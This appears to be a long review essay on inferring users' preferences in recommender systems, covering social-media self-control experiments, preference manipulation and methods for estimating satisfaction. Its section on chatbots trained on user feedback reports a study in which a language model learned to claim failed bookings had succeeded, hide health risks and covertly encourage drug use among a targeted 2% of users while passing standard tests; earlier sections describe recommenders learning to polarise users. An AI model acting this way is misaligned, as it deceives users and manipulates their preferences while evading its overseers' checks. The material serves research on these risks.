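People choose commitment devices, such as a time limit or a locked clinic, when temptation is weaker, which makes these choices appealing evidence about their preferences, but people can be wrong about commitments too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied contracts that penalised people for not going to the gym often enough and gave no financial reward if they went. Many of the 1,248 people in the experiment took up these contracts and exercised more as a result. But noisy judgements of what the contracts were worth, and incorrect beliefs, also influenced who accepted them, so accepting a contract doesn't prove that someone has correctly identified a self-control problem.

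Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants repeatedly chose limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym-goers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. This is a good reply, since someone who had set a limit by mistake could have removed it the next day. They also say that different signs of a self-control problem go together, but the evidence for this is mixed. In their data, how much people would pay for the limits had a correlation of only 0.20 with how tight they set them, and 0.08 with their score on an addiction questionnaire. A measure based on how much people valued the bonus as an incentive correlated more strongly with the tightness of their limits, at 0.47.

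The dollar valuations also deserve some caution. Participants knew that a computer had randomly selected some of them to receive what they chose, but it had selected only five. If limits are worth paying for, it is also odd that only about 5% of the people surveyed at the start already used an app to restrict their phone use. Allcott and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that existing tools are too easy to evade and that many people don't know about them.

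Even genuine demand for limits doesn't establish which theory of self-control is right, and the same is true when addicts pay for restrictions. Allcott and colleagues' model adds a fixed temptation to each hour of use, and they note that it makes similar predictions to present bias. This ambiguity may not matter much to someone deciding whether to offer optional limits, because the limits could help whichever theory is right.

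It is still an assumption that the advance choice should count for more than the choice to keep scrolling. The experiment gives it some support, because people also approved of the results afterwards. At the start, participants wanted to use their phones 19% less on average. The limits narrowed this gap between actual and ideal use by about 5 percentage points, and the bonus narrowed it by about 9. People with the limits were also more likely to think that their phones made their lives better. A sceptic could treat these survey answers as more behaviour to be explained, but it would be strange for an assistant to ignore them.

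### Large differences between people

Individual effects vary widely around the 31% average. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. (Their earlier working paper gave 26% instead of 22%.) They inferred this variation from how tightly people set their limits, so it depends on the same model as the average.

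In a survey at the start of the experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, while 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. A recommender that treated 31% of everyone's viewing as a mistake would overestimate the problem for some people and underestimate it for others. Optional limits don't require the designer to know who has a problem. Both the limits and the bonus improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had initially reported more addiction or more interest in restricting their use.

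The average gains were small. The bonus raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, while the limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The improvements people reported were mostly better concentration and less distraction, and neither intervention had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A few weeks may be too short to change these, but the results don't suggest that spending an hour less on these apps greatly improves the average adult's life.

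The estimated financial loss is also modest. Suppose temptation is worth $1.09 an hour to someone and adds 24.3 minutes of use a day. Those minutes range from being worth about as much as the alternative to being worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss is half of $1.09 an hour. That comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues note that this is close to the $4.20 people would pay for the limits. But the two figures are less comparable than they seem, because people will pay only to avoid temptation that they foresee. If they foresee three quarters of it, the same formula gives about $2.60.

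Across all American social media users, $4.62 per person would add up to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't mean social media does more harm than good. They cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, after subtracting what people pay.

None of these dollar figures includes the direct effect of past use on well-being, which is central to Becker and Murphy's account of harmful addictions. Months of heavy use might damage someone's sleep and attention, or help them keep in touch with distant friends. The experiment couldn't measure this effect. In the simple version of the model, people ignore the future consequences of today's use, so we can't infer from their choices whether those consequences are good or bad. An IRL method fitted to the same behaviour couldn't infer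 this either.

### Beyond adults in 2020

The participants were younger than American adults overall (34 on average, compared with 48) and more likely to have a college education (67%, compared with 30%). Allcott and colleagues also dropped almost half of the people who completed the first survey, either because they already used an app to limit their phone use or because they failed checks on data quality. Adjusting for demographic differences made the estimated self-control problem larger, but it can't correct for the fact that everyone in the study had agreed to install an app that monitored their phone.

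The experiment began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. Their recollections of 2019 suggest that they had similar problems with self-control before the pandemic. Since the experiment, short videos chosen by recommenders have become much more common, which could have changed both how much people enjoy social media and how much it tempts them.

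The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched how much they wanted to use each app. Allcott and colleagues expect that adding the feature to phones without this guidance would have a smaller effect. Apple and Google already provide time limits, but most built-in tools like these let people override a limit immediately.

*You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that most people overestimate how addicted they are, and distinguishes clinical addiction from a bad habit. This is a reason for caution about the addiction questionnaires, but it doesn't undermine the main results, which come from recorded phone use. People can also benefit from a time limit without being clinically addicted.

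The experiment included nobody under 18, although the public debate centres on adolescents. Its effects were similar among participants under 30, but this is only weak evidence about children. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes a randomised experiment with 269 people aged 13 to 17, whose phones recorded more than 1.2 million interactions over six weeks. It tested whether making teenagers pause and decide as they open an app disrupts habitual use. The pause resembles the breaks in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but comes before a session instead of during it.

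American courts have also begun to consider whether platforms are responsible for addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using their platforms from an early age had harmed her mental health (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). The judge denied the companies' requests for a new trial, and both filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

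In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that regulation and litigation need a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. They propose calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test autoplay by asking a random sample of users each evening whether they want it on the next day. If most of them turned it off but watched for longer whenever it was on, the extra viewing would be poor evidence that they liked autoplay.

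## When the recommender changes what people want

Asking users each evening whether they want autoplay the next day is a good test only if the platform hasn't already changed how they would answer. Addiction changes people too, but in Becker and Murphy's model the stock of past use grows by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what a researcher infers from the record. A recommender uses what it infers about a user's likes to choose what they see next, so it partly produces the behaviour it learns from. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that this makes it hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

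When a recommender manipulates someone, IRL may infer their current preference correctly and still be a bad guide, because the person would have objected beforehand to acquiring that preference. This differs from the case of the smoker who wants to quit, whose preference is stable but whom IRL misreads.

### Two days with a news feed

Suppose a news feed shows a reader one item a day. The reader clicks on 60% of essays and 30% of angry posts. Seeing a single angry post changes them permanently, so that from the next day they click on 95% of angry posts, while their interest in essays stays the same. The expected clicks over two days are:

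| Items shown | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, then essay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Angry post, then angry post | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Essay, then angry post | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Angry post, then essay | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over one day shows essays, while one that maximises clicks over both days shows angry posts. Over ten days the gap widens, with 8.85 clicks for the angry-post strategy against 6 for essays. Judged by the reader's original tastes, two angry posts are worth only half as much as two essays. The recommender only has to learn that showing angry posts early leads to more clicks later, which it can do without any concept of taste.

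An IRL method that used the softmax rule with α = 1 would infer that clicking on an angry post is worth 0.8 less to the reader than scrolling past it on the first day, and 2.9 more on the second. Both estimates are correct, but if the researcher had only the second day's data, the feed would seem to be giving the reader what they want.

### Learning to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this strategy user tampering. They call it "learnable" if a recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' tastes or opinions. A recommender "exploits" it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes. The second definition is precise but hard to apply to a real platform, because nobody can repeat the training in that world.

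In user tampering, the recommender changes what the user wants, while its reward function keeps counting clicks correctly. This differs from reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that calculates its own reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed fixes for reward tampering therefore won't work against user tampering. One that might is to score recommendations by a model of the user's earlier tastes instead of by actual clicks, but then someone who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would keep getting the old recommendations.

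To test whether a standard algorithm, Q-learning, would learn the strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans click more on their own side's articles, a simplified version of an effect that researchers have reported among social media users. The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring a left-wing user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrist users centrist articles, because tampering had no effect on those users.

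A recommender can get more clicks by first showing a user articles they rarely click on, if doing so makes them click more often on other articles later. One of the simulated users initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Suppose the recommender instead started with ten right-wing articles, and these raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. The ten right-wing articles would get one click and the next 20 left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16.

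A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy was about as good. The comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the random articles also came from the opposing side and polarised the user. The simulation is good evidence that ordinary training can find a tampering strategy if one exists, but it can't show that one exists on real platforms, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users.

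### Predicting the shift before deployment

Ideally, a platform would learn how a new recommender changes people before using it on them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this with existing logs. Their model represents a user's current preferences as a list of numbers u, and each item as a similar list x. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product u·x. The user picks an item from each set of recommendations by a version of the softmax rule.

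A neural network reads a user's past recommendations and choices and outputs a probability for each possible set of preferences u at the next step. The log records the user's choices but not u, so the softmax rule converts these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the log. This is essentially IRL with a reward function that can change over time. To test a new recommender, a computer simulates the user's choice from its recommendations, adds both to the history and repeats the process.

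The designers then compare the predicted preferences with ones they consider safe. Carroll and colleagues suggest two candidates. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" shifts, meaning the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random. The distance between the predicted preferences and the safe ones is:

Distance = sum over time of (engagement with the chosen items under the predicted preferences − engagement with the same items under the safe preferences)

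In the news example, if we count clicks as engagement and treat the original tastes as safe, two angry posts have a distance of 1.25 − 0.6 = 0.65, and two essays have a distance of zero.

Carroll and colleagues penalise such shifts by training a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the items users choose: engagement under their current preferences, under their initial preferences and under their naturally shifted preferences. With just the first two scores, the essays would total 2.4 and the angry posts 1.85, which is enough for the recommender to keep the reader on essays.

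They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and most users started in about the same place. In some parts of the circle, users chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Four recommenders trained directly on these users had the following average scores over a session:

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural shifts |
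|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender drew users into a narrow range of tastes, and their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly. The penalty prevented most of this, but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The penalised recommender's engagement was still within 8% of what the short-sighted one achieved without a penalty.

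A real platform couldn't train on known preferences, so the more important test used only what the network had learned from 7,500 logged sessions. A penalised recommender trained on the network's simulated choices did almost as well when tested on the original users, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. However, the network overestimated the unpenalised long-run recommender, predicting a score of 2.05 by natural shifts when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it would be more useful for comparing recommenders than for deciding whether one is safe enough to deploy.

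Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender does better by changing people's preferences, and they warn that real preferences may change in more complicated ways. Their u stands for whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, so if a feed became more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, and a user gave in to it more often, the network would record this as a change of taste.

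### Who decides which shifts are safe?

In this method, the designers decide which changes in preference to penalise. Keeping people close to their initial preferences would penalise a recommender that helped someone learn to enjoy opera. If someone has used a platform for years, the platform may also have partly shaped their "initial" preferences.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how people's preferences would develop if they could see and digest all the available content and choose freely from it. No such data exist, so they use a random recommender as a stand-in. A random feed stops the recommender from influencing which items appear, but it still reflects what creators have uploaded, and creators may have been catering to an earlier recommender for years. Even in the simulation, random recommendations changed people's tastes.

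Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes, because any list of safe shifts will be incomplete. Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but object that this version doesn't consider whether the user welcomes the change.

### A reward function for each state of mind

The later paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the problem of inferring preferences by assuming that a system already knows every preference a person could come to have and how its actions would lead to each one. The question is which of these preferences the system should try to satisfy.

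The paper replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ. The parameter θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. The same action can therefore have a different value for each state the person might be in. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

One could instead add θ to the ordinary state, as the theory of rational addiction does with past consumption. But the natural way to use such a model is to score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which assumes an answer to the question of which preferences should count. It leaves out what the person thinks today about how a system should treat them after their preferences have changed.

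In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone, which lets him return to his usual views. His evaluations of each step are:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

If each step is scored by the user's preferences at that moment, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone is worth 30, so the best policy is to convert him. Over one or two steps, it would be better to leave him alone, because the gains wouldn't outweigh the initial loss.

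### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Scoring each moment by current preferences is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Objective | What counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock people into them |
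| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those, and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, for the next step only | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
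| ParetoUD | All possible preferences, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained for long-run engagement roughly follow the first objective. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. The second objective is even worse for Bob. Under it, converting him is the best action even if there is only one step, since he will approve afterwards.

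Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts with his usual views. If he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, the same objective keeps him one, even if he later has doubts. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he is miserable.

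A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence but can hide the harm done by others. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the feed less later, so a recommender optimised only for today's clicks has no incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But longer horizons also reward slower kinds of influence. Their paper proves this for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could without changing them, real-time reward favours the change whenever the horizon is long enough. The news example meets this condition because the system gets 0.95 clicks a day after the change and at most 0.6 without it.

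ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal that still allows some influence. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be made better under some of those preferences without becoming worse under others. For Bob, only leaving him alone qualifies. ParetoUD also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for a feed that has to show something.

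Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up real-time rewards assumes we can compare the numbers given by two different versions of Bob. A defender of real-time reward relies on this assumption when arguing that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. If Bob understood the rule, he could raise his initial objection from −100 to −1,000 to avoid being converted. The believer could raise his own numbers in response, and neither version of Bob is obviously the one reporting honestly.

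The most serious problem for all eight objectives comes from the example of Diana, who is lying on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An app can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she does want them, even for times when she is tired. The paper gives Diana's evaluations the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but any rule that depends only on these numbers must treat the two cases alike. ParetoUD, for example, would not nudge Diana.

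Carroll and colleagues accept that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as how the change happens or whether the person wanted it, but they doubt that anyone could collect all of these facts about a real person. They conclude that designers must either be so cautious that their systems often do nothing, or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory that settles these questions.

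### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose to collect one of the missing facts directly, namely people's preferences about their own preferences, which the paper calls meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also generally approve of their preferences changing through learning and experience, but disapprove of someone else deliberately changing those preferences without permission.

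With this information, a recommender could help the mushroom-hater acquire the taste, and it could avoid strengthening a guilty pleasure. If it could predict how an item would affect someone, it could ask for their consent first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also show users the interests it has inferred and let them correct it. A user who had watched several musicals from the 1970s could say that this wasn't a new interest.

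This would distinguish Diana from Bob if Diana had agreed in advance to be nudged. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes in preferences, which their current model can't do explicitly. But Bob might object to becoming a conspiracy believer beforehand and be glad of it afterward. A rule requiring consent in advance favors the earlier Bob's preferences. That seems reasonable for conspiracy theories, but it is the same kind of normative choice as before.

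Asking for consent also requires predicting accurately how each item will affect a particular person. Carroll and colleagues' network makes such predictions only for simulated users with simple preferences. People might also start to dismiss frequent requests without thinking, as they do with the breaks they swipe past.

Ashton and Franklin themselves point out that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first, and then change their preferences with their full approval. They believe meta-preferences are more stable, so this should be harder, but leave open how much harder. A platform would also have to infer meta-preferences from what people say and do, which brings back the earlier problems. Joe, who regrets his cake at the mirror but not in the cafeteria, might report different meta-preferences in each place.

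People may also defend themselves against a recommender's influence. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), someone who always clicks on recommendations drifts towards the opinions they contain, while someone who gradually uses the platform less drifts back to their original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks. This defence works only for people who notice the drift while they still dislike it.

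### Do real recommenders shift preferences?

The best recent evidence concerns political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. They worked independently of the company and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study.

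Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

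Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, probably because the algorithm promotes posts by conservative activists, and some users start following them and continue to do so after it is turned off. This could also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, since it only replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. If recommendations have lasting effects, switching the recommender off now won't reveal how a platform's users would have developed without it.

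The asymmetry is less certain than it looks, because the two comparisons involve different people. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, and they may be easier to influence for other reasons. The changes may also reflect new information or misinformation rather than new values. The experiment doesn't show tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense either. The feed changed opinions, but nothing suggests that it did so because people with those opinions are easier to keep engaged.

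There is less evidence about recommenders trained for long-run engagement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a live video recommender whose designers assumed that today's recommendations affect what users want tomorrow. One change to its training almost tripled how often it nominated videos from outside the usual top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the study didn't isolate any benefit from planning around users' changing preferences. The training changed which videos people saw, but these results don't show that it changed their preferences.

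A better test would randomly assign new users to a short-sighted or a long-run recommender for several months, then give everyone the same varied feed. Lasting differences in what users chose would be good evidence that the recommenders had changed their tastes differently, but the platform would still have to ask users whether they minded the change.

### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings have a similar incentive, and more ways to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). At first the model behaved well in almost all cases, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

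When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when it wasn't mentioned. A thumbs-up for this answer reflects the user's false belief that the booking went through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more of them tried it. This is the closest the experiment comes to changing what people want. It is also one of the less realistic parts, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because they set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated later answers more highly.

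In another setting, users described a problem to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

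Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

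These conversations were only one or two turns long, so the chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead to find these strategies. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same. The study involved no real users, so it can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. But the 2% result means that even if few people would, the harm would be hard to detect, because a developer who looked only at the ratings would see a chatbot that had learned to give each user what they liked.

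## Recommenders that try to infer satisfaction

Thumbs-ups are only one signal of whether people like what a platform shows them. Twitter also recorded clicks, replies, shares and how long people lingered over a post. Designers usually give each signal a weight and add them up, but the right weights are hard to know, because people reply to posts that make them angry and click on posts to find out what they are about. The weights also need to change with the product. Once Twitter began playing videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence of interest. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer how much people value what they see, instead of just predicting what they will click on.

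### Trusting one button

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat one signal as reliable. They assume that someone who presses "See less often" on a Twitter notification didn't value it. Their method treats everything else people do as evidence of unknown strength, and estimates that strength from data. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) describes this as assuming rationality for just one strong signal. Standard IRL assumes it for every action.

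Suppose people value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of all notifications. Since nobody presses it on a notification they value, they must press it on 2% of the ones they don't. If people who reply to a notification press the button only 0.2% of the time, then one reply in ten comes from someone who didn't value it, so a reply implies a 90% chance of value. In general:

Chance of value = 1 − (button rate among people who do this) ÷ (button rate for notifications people don't value)

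This formula fails for clicks because people often click on a notification to see what it is before pressing the button. If 3% of people who click go on to press it, the formula gives a −50% probability of value. Milli and colleagues' simplest model had this problem, giving negative probabilities for most behaviours. They rounded these up to zero and then built a better model.

The better model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. In the full version, whether someone presses the button depends on whether they saw, clicked or opened the notification, as well as on whether they valued it. The researchers therefore had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. To do this, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that people valued none of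 the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

For example, suppose people click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. They then click on 7% of unvalued notifications. Half of the chosen notifications are unvalued, so these account for 35% of clicks on chosen ones, and a clicked one has a 65% chance of being valued.

Milli and colleagues fitted the models to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. These are some of the results:

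| Behaviour | Simplest model | Without the effect of clicking and opening on the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watch the video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Reply | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Favourite | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Linger for over 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 99% |
| Quote the post | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The starting point is 50%, and almost any interest in a notification should raise it, so only the full model's numbers look reasonable. The model also handles combinations of behaviors that a weighted sum can't. If someone spends a long time in the app after opening a notification from their phone's home screen, the model gives a 91% chance that they valued the notification. The chance is only 64% if they clicked on it inside the app, when they were already using Twitter.

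Milli and colleagues didn't report whether the method increased engagement, because they expect value and engagement to differ. They list five kinds of evidence that would support a measure of value and provide one of them, by showing that the behaviours relate to value in plausible ways. This is fairly weak evidence, since they revised the model after an earlier version gave implausible results. They also suggest checking whether the inferred value predicts what users say in surveys, which would be a stronger test.

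The comparison between random and chosen notifications is a weak point. If people actually valued 20% of the random ones, a click in the example above would imply a 75% chance that the person valued the notification. The researchers also warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. If it chose more tempting notifications, the method would count the extra clicks as evidence of value.

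Temptation may also affect who presses "See less often". Someone absorbed in an angry argument they will later regret is probably less likely to press it than someone who is bored. But the model assumes that, among people who click on a notification they don't value, those who linger are as likely to press the button as those who leave at once. It therefore probably overestimates how much people value whatever holds their attention, and the 99% for lingering may be too high.

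### Whether people come back

Another approach ignores what people do during a session and looks at when they return. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, suggest that useful content keeps bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of moreish content soon fades. They model each person's visits as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily makes further events more likely. (Seismologists use such processes too.) The rate of visits at a given moment is:

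μ + sum over past sessions of [a₁β₁·exp(−β₁t) + a₂β₂·exp(−β₂t)]

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and t is the time since each past session. Each session directly triggers a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose we measure time in days and use the values from the researchers' simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A moreish session has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and a useful session has the reverse. Both kinds directly trigger 500 extra visits per 1,000 sessions, but at different times:

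| When the extra visits happen | Moreish sessions | Useful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | 275 | 152 |
| Later on the first day | 181 | 199 |
| After the first day | 44 | 149 |

A platform that counted only visits would rate the two equally good. The timing distinguishes them, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session lengths can't separate value from temptation even with unlimited data.

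To learn which content is useful to someone, the method describes each item by a list of numbers. It describes each user by two such lists, one for impulse and one for usefulness. The better a session's items match one of the user's lists, the larger the corresponding value of *a*. The platform already knows the items' lists and chooses the user's lists to make the observed visit times as probable as possible. It then recommends the items that best match the user's list for usefulness.

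Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method finds the right lists with enough data, provided that the two effects fade at different speeds, the content is varied enough, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Real recommenders may well violate the last condition, since they respond to what each user has been doing.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. With enough data, it recovered the users' lists, except when both effects faded at the same speed. Recommending by estimated usefulness got the highest possible score, while recommending by engagement got about half that as soon as what tempted users differed slightly from what was useful to them. The drop was probably so sharp because each simulated item closely matched one pure type of content. I would expect a gentler decline with more mixed items.

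The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who seem very similar. This would help, but people with similar viewing records may still differ in which parts of their viewing they regret.

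The biggest problem is that this method assumes anything with a lasting effect on visits is useful. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of the model. But Allcott and colleagues found in their field experiment that habits can fade slowly too, and this method would attribute a slow-fading habit to usefulness. It would also treat a smoker's daily visits to the same shop over thirty years as evidence of great satisfaction.

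Some useful content also gives people no reason to return. A video that teaches someone to fix a leaking tap may lead to fewer visits than one that leaves out a step. The researchers cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated on average, and they expect the method to give better information than engagement does, even if the model is only roughly right. That seems plausible for a news site but less so for a gambling app.

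### A reward model learned from clicks

*MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the project closest to ordinary IRL. It is designed to infer how satisfied users feel after each item, which the paper calls the mental reward. Its motivating example is someone who clicks on a news story because of its headline and then feels uncomfortable after reading it.

The method treats the user as the agent in a Markov decision process. The state is the user's history and the item on the screen, and the action is a positive or negative response, such as clicking or skipping. MTRec assumes that users choose actions to maximise their total mental reward over time, apart from softmax noise. It first finds action values Q that explain the observed choices, then subtracts the value of what comes next:

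Mental reward = Q(s, a) − γ × V(next state)

V(s) = ln[the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

MTRec is distributional in that it estimates ten values for each action instead of one, representing points on the range from low to high. These are meant to capture how the same item can please someone one day and annoy them another. However, the formula for the mental reward uses only their average. The platform then adds the mental reward to the recommender's usual training objective, so that the recommender is trained for both clicks and high mental rewards.

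It isn't clear that this method can detect the disappointed reader. Suppose a reader has an even chance of clicking on a story. If they skip it, they have an even chance of clicking on the next story about the same topic, but if they click, disappointment reduces that chance to 10%. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the session ends after the second story. If skipping always has a reward of zero, the first click must be worth 0.53 more than skipping, because the reader gives up some future enjoyment for it. If we instead assume that the rewards for clicking and skipping always add up to zero, the same behaviour implies that the first click is worth 0.46 less than skipping.

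We can't determine from the clicks which of these is right. Skalse and Abate illustrate this ambiguity with the gym membership. MTRec resolves it by penalising large rewards, but that penalty has no particular connection with how the reader felt. The method also assumes that people foresee the consequences of clicking, whereas the disappointed reader clicked because they didn't know what the story was like.

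Zhao and colleagues tested MTRec in three settings:

| Setting | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews of books and electronics | How well it predicted whether someone would write a review, and a score that favours long sequences of activity | Small gains in prediction, larger gains in the activity score |
| A simulated shopping site | Share of recommended items that users clicked on | Rose from 54% to 68% with one algorithm and from 71% to 91% with another |
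| A short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users | Viewing time over seven days | Rose by about 7% |

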